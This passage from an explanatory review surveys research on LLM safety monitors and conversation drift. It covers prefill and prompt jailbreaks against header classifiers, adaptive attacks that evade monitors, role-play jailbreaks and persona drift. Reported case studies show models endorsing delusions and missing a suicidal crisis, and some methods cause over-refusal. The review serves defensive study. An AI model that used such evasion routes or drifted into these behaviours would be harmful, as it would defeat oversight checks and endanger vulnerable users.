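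Better training might move that point a long way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely a safety-trained model is than an unaligned one to produce each token of a harmful answer. Over tokens 20 to 100, its staged training raised the average difference in log-probability from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, that means a typical harmful token went from about 27 to about 8,000 times less likely. But these measurements stop well short of 500 tokens.

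The header classifier stayed close to 100% on all the open models tested, even with 2,500-token prefills. The lookahead version depended more on the model's own safety training. It exceeded 95% on most of the well-aligned models but did worse on others, such as a version of DeepSeek-R1. The classifier still worked on that model, so the model's internal state apparently encoded the harm even when the header didn't lead it to refuse.

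On Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers could test only the lookahead version, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internal state. They approximated the header by adding another assistant message after the prefill. Without this message, Claude refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. With it, the refusal rate was above 95% after a 500-token prefill, and at least 90% at every length up to 2,500 tokens on all four sets of requests.

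That model is now old; Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's current models no longer accept prefills, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

### How far the test can be trusted

For the undefended and recovery-trained models, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so these refusal rates may be too low, as in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Keyword matching is less of a problem for scoring the lookahead version, because the answer stops when the check finds a refusal. But in actual use, the check could miss a refusal with unusual wording.

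A more serious concern is that the classifier could score well partly by recognising the style of the model that wrote its harmful training examples. Those examples came from a GPT model fine-tuned to be harmful, like the one that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless examples came from other collections. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as "out of distribution", which is true of the sets of requests but much less true of the harmful answers.

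The classifier also worked when the protected model wrote the harmful text itself, so style can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, the researchers used four kinds of attack that change only the user's prompt. They checked the answer every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check produced a refusal. The table shows the average success rate of the four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests.

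| Model | No defence | Self-reflection | Granite Guardian | Header with lookahead | Header with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

These results are better evidence for the classifier than the prefill test is, because text that Gemma or Qwen writes itself probably resembles the training examples less closely. They also show how much the lookahead version relies on earlier safety training, since 60% of attacks on Ministral still got through. Recovery training, tested on two of these models, lowered the attack success rate to 12.0% on Llama-2 but only to 62.5% on Gemma.

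According to the abstract of *Any-Depth Alignment*, the method cuts the average success of prompt attacks to below 3%. That holds for the classifier on AdvBench, where the average across the five models is 2.5%, but on a second set of 100 requests the average is about 5%. Granite Guardian did better than the header classifier on four of the five models in the table, so the header classifier's advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and needs less computation.

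Just 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instruction data cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate on 100-token prefills from 90% to 10%. The header classifier still caught more than 99% of such prefills after 1,000 steps, but it was much less stable against attacks through the prompt. The success rate of one paraphrasing attack against it rose from 2% on the original Gemma to 50% after 500 steps.

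Part of that increase may be an artefact of the scoring, which counts any unflagged answer as a successful attack, even a harmless one. Part of it probably comes from changes in the internal state that the classifier reads. Switching off the fine-tuned changes only during the check lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 38%. A company that fine-tunes its model should therefore test the classifier again, and probably retrain it.

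### False alarms and computing cost

Both versions rarely interrupted answers to harmless prompts. On Gemma, the classifier flagged none of the answers in two mathematics tests and 0.3% of those in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 13.2% for Llama Guard on MMLU. The classifier flagged at most 1.8% of answers on any of the eight harmless test sets.

The XSTest figures for the checks count only the answers that the checks flagged. Gemma also refused 14.0% of XSTest's harmless requests without any added defence, so a user of the combined system would encounter both kinds of refusal. With the lookahead version, the total refusal rate could be from 14.0% to 20.2%, depending on how much the two overlap.

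Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to generate one token, because the system reuses computations already done for the answer. The extra memory is only 2–3 megabytes. With a check every 100 tokens, a 2,000-token answer would need 20 checks, or about half a second of computing. The lookahead version also generates and discards up to 20 tokens for every 100 it keeps.

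For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that a guard model of similar size needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token answer. These figures assume that the guard model reads the whole answer from scratch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate classifier at Anthropic that reads an answer in batches as the model writes it and stores its earlier computations. A guard model used this way doesn't have to start again at every check or wait for the answer to end, but it still needs far more compute than a linear classifier.

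### Whether this is still prefix steering

In the lookahead version, the header is a prefix to the next 20 tokens and can steer them into a refusal. Its influence has to last for only those 20 tokens, because the system supplies a new header at the next check. The method therefore doesn't make a single prefix more durable. Between checks, the answer continues exactly as it would have without the defence.

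The result also shows that a prefix's share of attention can be a poor guide to its effect. If all tokens had equal scores, a five-token header after 2,500 tokens of harmful text would receive about 0.2% of the attention. At that depth, the imitation header still brought Claude's refusal rate to at least 90%. The header's learned role and its position right before the new text evidently matter more than its share of attention.

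The classifier version is better described as a monitor. It uses the header to get a clear reading of the model's internal state, but no part of the answer follows that header. The model's ability to recognise harmful text is what lasts over 2,500 tokens, and the software around the model acts on that recognition.

The assistant header is a convenient cue for getting a model to recognize that its answer is harmful, but probably not the only one. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* appends "Note that this is" to a partial answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". Checks during the answer separated harmful from harmless answers better than a check at the end. After light fine-tuning of the checking model, the method stopped an average of 95.1% of jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with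 80.1% for self-reflection.

A monitor may not need an inserted cue. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Claude Sonnet 4's internal state at ordinary tokens, combining all layers and averaging its scores over 16 tokens. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that the latest ordinary token gives a poor signal, but they read a single token at a single layer. The studies also used different models and kinds of harm, so they don't show how much the header would add to the Sonnet 4 classifier.

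Anthropic's final system uses a lightweight classifier to choose which conversations a larger one should examine. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

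### Long harmless passages and adaptive attackers

Long text can also weaken a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. If a classifier averages over a whole text, a short harmful passage affects the score less as the harmless text around it grows, much as a fixed prefix gets a smaller share of attention. Using the highest score from any ten-token window instead largely solved this. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research papers, reports that the change cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3%.

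Zhang and colleagues' prefills are the beginnings of answers written to be harmful throughout, so they don't test this problem. A harder test would put one dangerous paragraph in the middle of a long, harmless report and check whether it can still be detected at the next header. Unlike Lyu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also didn't test refusals interrupted by harmful text.

They also do not report an attack designed to evade the header check. An attacker who knew about the check could look for wording that makes both the answer and the state at the header seem harmless. The Gemini study is a reason for caution, because its improved classifiers did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Those classifiers read prompts rather than answers, so the result may not fully apply here.

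Struppek and colleagues point out that open-weight models have to depend mainly on their internal safeguards. However, anyone who runs such a model and can prefill its replies can also turn off the header checks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for models that a company hosts itself. The prompt attacks are the more relevant test for hosted models. Some harmful text may still reach the user before a check stops it, possibly a paragraph if checks run every 100 tokens.

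Zhang and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. As of early December, no one appears to have independently replicated or directly critiqued it. The related studies make it more credible that models can recognise harm partway through an answer, but the near-perfect results for repeating the header come from only one research group.

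## System prompts over the course of a conversation

A system prompt usually appears only once, unlike a repeated assistant header, and has to keep steering the model as the conversation grows. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that its influence can weaken within eight rounds of conversation. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later researchers have built on their method and disputed their explanation.

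### An eight-round test

Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user, and the other was the model under test. They wrote 100 system prompts, each of which set a language, a character, an answer format, a rule for multiple-choice answers, or facts to remember. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe could be a question about visiting London, and the program returned the probability that the answer was in French.

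To test a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the user's message with the probe, and had the model answer again. The probe was never part of the original conversation, so testing one round didn't affect the next.

On average across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. The researchers also scored the LLaMA model on its partner's instruction, which it had never seen, and found that the model gradually adopted that instruction. For example, a model told to speak French might start to sound joyful because its partner was told to be joyful. The researchers warn that attackers could exploit this.

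Imitation could therefore have caused the drift. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the partner an empty system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instruction was not responsible. Some probes also encouraged responses that broke the system prompt, such as asking a joyful character about its most disappointing experience. That would lower the scores, but it can't explain the decline by itself, because every round used the same probes.

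### Whether attention falls during a reply

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing attention, so they tracked its share of attention in one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the LaPA² correction, found no such plateau. In GPT-2 Medium, the prefix's share fell steadily as a single text grew, and a curve of the form $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the number of generated tokens, fitted the measurements closely. The two findings conflict directly because, as Li and colleagues themselves point out, a model continuing one text is in the same position as a chatbot writing a single reply.

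A true plateau in the system prompt's share of attention is easiest to tell from a slow decline in the early replies. If the system prompt has 100 tokens, each message has 200, and all attention scores are equal, the prompt's share would fall from 33% to 20% during the first reply, and the next user message would lower it to 14%. During the eighth reply, it would fall only from 3.2% to 3.0%, which would look like a plateau. If the share stayed level during the first reply, the attention head would have to be giving each prompt token increasing weight relative to the other tokens.

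LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, so one may well behave like this without being typical. The texts also differed. Yang and colleagues put a short phrase or a soft prefix before ordinary prose, while Li and colleagues used a chat format with another speaker's messages between the replies.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the plateau. A model represents each token as a vector, and the vectors of the system prompt lie within a narrow cone of directions. They prove that, in a simplified Transformer, the tokens the model generates stay close to this cone, while a user's tokens can widen it. But a token that resembles the prompt still receives some of the attention. If its attention score equals that of a prompt token, the prompt's share falls as the dilution formula predicts, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the plateau.

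The theory also gives little indication of how quickly a user's text should matter. One result guarantees that random user tokens will spread the cone over the whole space, but only after more than four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, with 8,192 dimensions, that is at least 32,768 tokens, eight times the model's context window. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real messages are not random, and a second result covers smaller expansions.

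In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured attention more broadly, averaging over all heads and layers of three open models. The system prompt's share of attention fell from turn to turn. In one conversation that they followed token by token, the share peaked at the start of each turn. That doesn't look like a plateau, but a single conversation is weak evidence. Labelling the same text as a user message instead of a system message hardly changed its share, so in these models the system label did not protect the prompt from dilution.

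Researchers could test this directly by measuring the share of every head's attention that goes to the system prompt while one chat model writes a long reply. They could then insert user messages into the same text and compare the shares at equal lengths. If the share falls just as fast without the user messages, length is enough to explain the decline. Swapping the speakers' labels would show whether any drops at the user messages come from the label or from the unfamiliar content.

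Even that would not show that lost attention causes disobedience. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) comes closer by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores to offset dilution. This removed or even reversed the model's forgetting of the prompt, which is evidence that dilution contributes to the forgetting. However, attention weights alone are misleading, according to the paper, because some tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying information about the prompt.

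A model can also disobey an instruction it can still recall. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o could repeat earlier instructions word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most others, yet it often failed to follow them. In one privacy example, attention was mainly on the latest request rather than on an earlier instruction to keep information secret.

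### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

A mistake in one reply can also lead to later mistakes. SysBench tested this with 500 system prompts, each followed by five user messages. In 356 of the conversations, later messages depended on earlier ones, and in the other 144 the messages were independent. GPT-4o judged whether each reply satisfied every relevant requirement, such as a format or a role, and its judgments agreed with human ones more than 94% of the time.

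Qin and colleagues report the percentage of conversations in which all replies so far were correct. This figure can only fall or stay level with each turn, even if the model doesn't drift. A model that gets each reply right 80% of the time, independently, will get all five replies in a conversation right only 33% of the time. The last column of the table applies this calculation to each model's score on the first reply.

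| Model | Questions | First reply correct (%) | All five correct (%) | All five expected without drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate | 77.8 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | Connected | 84.8 | 33.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | Separate | 72.2 | 20.1 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | Connected | 78.9 | 12.4 | 30.6 |

With separate questions, the results are almost exactly what a model with no drift would produce. The calculation isn't conclusive, because some conversations are harder than others, which would raise the expected figure and could hide a little drift. With connected questions, both models did clearly worse than expected. The later questions may have been harder, but the models' earlier mistakes probably contributed.

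In another experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with correct ones. This improved later replies in connected conversations, but in separate ones the change was about the size of random variation. If mistakes in the history are the problem, moving attention back to the system prompt may not be enough, because the model can still copy its earlier mistakes.

### Whether drift levels off

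Li and colleagues' results suggest that obedience keeps falling as a conversation goes on. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They measure it as the KL divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$ between a model's next-token predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference for staying on task. They then describe how it changes from one turn to the next:

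$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder. If $g$ is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, it pushes divergence back towards a level $D^*$.

In the first of two test settings, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user increasingly pushed for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the second, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated shop and airline conversations.

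Divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues estimated the stable level by fitting a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and taking $D^* = -a/b$. A negative slope $b$ means that divergence tends to fall after it has been high, which they interpret as a restoring force. The estimates for the rewriting task were as follows.

| Model | Level without reminders | Level with reminders | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders |
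|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 0.59 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.79 | 15.71 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.39 | 17.57 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

The slopes are weak evidence of a restoring force, because random noise around a fixed level would also produce a negative slope. Suppose each $D_t$ is an independent measurement with the same average and variance $\sigma^2$. A lower value will probably follow an unusually high one. The covariance between $D_t$ and the next change is $-\sigma^2$, which gives a slope of exactly −1. The change has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, and the line explains half of that variance ($R^2 = 0.5$). Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B both had slopes close to −1 and an $R^2$ of 0.49.

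The fit for the 8B model with reminders contradicts the theory. In the fitted equation, each turn multiplies the distance from $D^*$ by $1+b$. With a slope of −2.44, that factor is −1.44, so the divergence would swing back and forth across $D^*$ by growing amounts instead of settling. An eight-turn conversation gives only seven changes to fit a line to, so none of these slopes is very reliable.

Divergence didn't visibly grow over the study's short conversations, but the model may still have followed the system prompt less over time. The reference model is given the same conversation, so if both models drift in the same direction, the divergence between them can stay level.

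Reminders of the goal helped modestly. In the customer simulations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12%, and another model's rating of how well the replies fit the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The stable level rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B in the table, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall.

### Drift in models from 2026

Studies from 2026 show that newer models still drift, though by very different amounts. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models follow constraints on style, language or format over 50 turns. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% accuracy throughout, and even these two dropped by 9% and 13% between the first and last turns. Most of the others ended below 60%.

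The number of constraints mattered more than the length of the conversation alone. According to a summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), accuracy in SEQUOR fell by more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several. Replacing a constraint partway through restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster. SEQUOR takes its constraints from real conversations, so it is a better guide to ordinary use than a test in which two chatbots are given random instructions.

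In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found a much larger decline. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the symptoms visible in every four messages from 0 to 54, without seeing the student's description. Over 28 messages, half of them from the simulated student, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

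They call this persona drift, but the character came from a prompt, so it is instruction drift, which is a different problem from a model moving away from its own trained character. The score may also overstate how much the model stops following the prompt, because a student with ADHD wouldn't necessarily show the same symptoms in every part of a conversation.

Models tend to drift back towards their default behaviour. In a 100-turn test of GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash, *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that models told to be sarcastic became less hostile and those told to be cold became warmer, in both cases moving towards their default style.

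In *ANIMASK* (2026), by contrast, six models played characters in simulated stories, and the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits stayed consistent throughout. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no decline. This may be because the models kept needing the character's knowledge and relationships to continue the story, whereas the friend in the ADHD study didn't remind the student of the assigned symptoms. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models can still answer direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour has drifted.

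Li and colleagues' main finding therefore still holds for many models and instructions, but eight rounds isn't a general limit. None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' probe test, so the results don't show how much models have improved since 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also have successors.

For safety, the direction of the drift may matter more than its speed. If models drift towards their trained behaviour, they should change less when the system prompt repeats what safety training already taught than when it asks for something unusual, such as refusing all questions outside medicine. These studies mostly tested styles, formats and characters, so this remains an inference.

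### Boosting the original prompt

Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt without retraining the model. It raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else to match. The increase is proportionally larger when the original share is smaller. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 25% doubles to 50%, while a share of 4% increases fivefold to 20%.

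They compared it with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Strengthening any of the three methods reduced accuracy on MMLU, so the researchers compared them at settings where accuracy fell by about the same amount.

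Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Split-softmax did better than repeating the system prompt early in the conversation but worse later. Repeating the prompt takes up a substantial part of the context window. Split-softmax uses none of it, but requires access to the model's attention weights, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. The comparison used only five system prompts to save computing time, so small differences between the methods may not hold for other prompts.

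Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, revived the idea of exaggerating a difference between predictions. They contrast the developer's system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". If $z_{\text{sys}}$ and $z_{\text{def}}$ are the model's scores for the next token under the two prompts, the adjusted scores are

$$z = z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}})$$

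The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the system prompt, and setting it to zero leaves the model unchanged. At $\alpha = 1$, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 8.5 percentage points more of the requirements in a strict test of instruction following. The method needs about twice the computation because the model must process both versions.

It can also cause many needless refusals. One test gave models a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and checked whether they answered questions within that role and refused others. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

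| Setting | Relevant questions answered (%) | Off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Default prompt as contrast, $\alpha = 1$ | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Default prompt as contrast, $\alpha = 2$ | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| "Overly helpful" prompt as contrast, $\alpha = 3$ | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

Dong and colleagues write that models kept answering relevant questions, but all five models answered fewer of them when the default prompt was the contrast. Contrasting the system prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour largely avoided this, but was much less effective against disguised off-topic questions, which matter most if a user is trying to get around the restriction.

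Their main experiments don't test multi-turn conversations, and there is reason to doubt that the method would prevent drift. Like PREADD, it can only amplify an influence that the prompt still has. Suppose a refusal word has a probability of 20% under the system prompt and 5% under the default one. At $\alpha = 1$, its weight before rescaling is 0.2²/0.05, or 0.8. If drift has lowered the 20% to 6%, the weight is only about 0.07. This limit could also explain why classifier-free guidance did so poorly in later rounds.

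### Renewing the instruction

Repeating an instruction doesn't depend on how much influence the original still has. *Instruction Capacity* reports that, when a prompt contains many requirements, restating them at the end often brings compliance back to 90–100%. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of repeating instructions during a conversation. They added text before some of the simulated student's replies, then removed it so it didn't accumulate in the history.

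| Added text | When | Average score, start → end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 27.5 → 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After detected drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student | Fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student | After detected drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
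| Correction of specific behaviour | After detected drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the text helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed almost level over the four messages after a reminder or a full description, but fell by about five points over each stretch without one. By the end, repeating the text five times helped only slightly more than repeating it three times. Waiting to repeat it until drift appeared was not clearly better than a fixed schedule, perhaps because the model had already changed by then.

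The most effective intervention was to tell the model which behaviours it was now showing too little or too much. This requires regular ratings of the conversation and a second model to write the correction. In the study, the same system produced the ratings and measured success, so the correction may partly have taught the model to display what that system scored.

*DIAL* (2026) suggests that training can also help, provided the steering continues throughout the conversation. The method steers every token towards a chosen concept. After long-context training, its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, compared with 0.75 at the tenth turn without that training. In a related version, the instruction is a line of text. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model began to lose the concept in the second and scored 0.12 at the tenth, despite the same long-context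 training.

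## The assistant persona in long conversations

A chatbot can drift from its default character, the helpful assistant, even without a system prompt. This character comes from training, so it doesn't depend on the model's continued attention to a written instruction. But in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that three open models moved away from it in certain kinds of conversation, a change they call persona drift.

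### Measuring distance from the assistant

The researchers first needed to measure how assistant-like a model is at a given moment. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. The models also answered the questions as themselves. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express the assigned character.

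In each layer, Lu and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over the tokens of the answers, which gave one vector $a$ for the default assistant and one vector $r_k$ for each of $K$ characters. The Assistant Axis points from the average character to the assistant:

$$v \propto a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Projecting a reply onto the axis means averaging its activations into a vector $h$ and computing the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its default state, and a low value means it resembles the model's state during role play. Plotting this value for each reply shows how the model's state changes during a conversation.

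Pushing activations towards the assistant end of the axis made the models give far fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a character. Pushing the other way made them more likely to claim a human name or life history. Base models pushed towards the assistant end more often described themselves as therapists and consultants. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, much as safety training relies on a base model's existing ability to continue a refusal.

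### Which conversations cause drift

For the conversation test, another model played the user and the chatbot had no system prompt. Each of the three tested models had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The researchers repeated this with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one of them behaved unusually.

In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept replies near the assistant end. The messages that led to low projections disclosed emotional distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

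Lu and colleagues then tried to predict each reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. This explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position.

The second figure can be low even if position depends only on the latest message, because consecutive messages are usually alike. If the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5, it would explain only about 12% of the variation in movement. The results therefore fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion.

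But they don't rule out a gradual build-up. A message from late in a therapy conversation also reveals the subject and roughly how far the conversation has gone, so it can predict a position that earlier messages helped to produce. Adding the model's previous position as a predictor would show how much the history matters.

### From drift to harmful answers

To test whether distance from the assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely, the researchers had the models answer a harmless question in character and then asked a harmful one. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

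Those correlations mean that position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation between openings. The character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

This experiment moved the models by assigning them characters, but in the therapy conversations they drifted without being told to play one. The evidence that ordinary drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies in which a person or another model played a vulnerable user. As the projections fell, the models began to endorse the user's delusions or withdrawal from other people, and one failed to recognise a suicidal crisis. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen.

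### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection. At each token, it changes the activations $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

If the axis is the unit vector $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the minimum is 3, and $h=(5,\,-2.5)$, then the projection is $3-2=1$, which is 2 below the minimum. The formula adds $2v$, giving $(6.2,\,-0.9)$, whose projection is 3. The part of $h$ at right angles to the axis stays the same. If the projection had been 4, the formula would have left $h$ unchanged.

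The correction worked best in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each model. On 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a character, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without it, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% reduction roughly 26–35% would still succeed.

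The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using the same kinds of tests they used to evaluate the method, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Pushing the models towards the assistant slightly increased refusals in some of them, but most of the improvement came from answers that engaged with the question and suggested something harmless.

A system prompt acts from one place in the text, but capping enforces the same minimum at every token, from the first to the thousandth. J-Anchor's correction of the refusal signal works similarly.

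However, capping controls only how close a model stays to its trained character. It can't make the model reply in French or refuse questions outside medicine, as a system prompt can. Like split-softmax, it also needs access to the model's internals.

The 60% figure comes from single questions. For long conversations, the evidence is again the case studies, which the researchers replayed with capping and the same user messages. The capped models avoided the harmful replies and encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people. A replay can't show how the users would have reacted to the better replies. Also, none of the three models is a frontier model, and none was tested as a reasoning model.

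### Where conversations between models end up

The other speaker can influence where a model ends up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They paired either two copies of one model or two different models, and instructed one side to support a statement and the other to oppose it.

The researchers turned each reply into a vector representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of a model started in much the same region but moved apart over time, with each model ending in its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the states a physical system settles into. They also cite an example from Anthropic, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual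 gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols.

Their main score for separation is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model $A$ and those of its nearest neighbour $B$ by the spread of $A$'s own endpoints. If $W$ is a model's spread and $\mu$ its average endpoint, this equals

$$S_A=\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and their scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. But the formula gives at least 1 for any data, and two regions with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar places and that the models also moved apart in discussions without assigned sides.

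When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. To see which model had moved, the researchers measured how far model $A$'s endpoint $m$ had shifted from its usual endpoint $s_A$ towards its partner's, $s_B$:

$$\alpha=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means a model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. But the models also moved sideways by about 0.7–0.9 on the same scale, so their endpoints were far from a simple blend of the two models' usual endpoints.

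GPT models told to oppose a statement became more supportive during the debate, while Grok 4.1 held firmly to its supporting role. The GPT models' shift resembles Li and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can adopt its partner's instruction, and suggests a chatbot's partner affects how long its system prompt works.

Ko and Geiping didn't measure harmful answers, and their regions describe the text of replies, not positions on the Assistant Axis. Their main analysis uses only the last reply, so it doesn't prove that a model that ends in a characteristic region after 20 turns would stay there. Discussions without assigned sides give more direct evidence of settling, because each model's stated opinion levelled off at its own value.

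### A formula for a sudden switch

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, propose that a model can switch abruptly from good text to bad. Their 2025 paper, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, contains the first version of a formula for when this happens. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported that a later study of the formula appeared in the journal *Patterns* on October 8, 2026.

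George Washington University's *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025) described the cause as attention stretched too thin, which sounds like dilution. In the fuller derivation in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), the cause is competition between two possible continuations. Let the vectors $C$, $B$ and $D$ stand for the conversation so far, good text and bad text. In a simplified model with one attention head, the next passage is bad if the attention-weighted average of the earlier text has a larger dot product with $D$ than with $B$. After $n$ good passages, and leaving out a scaling constant, that condition is

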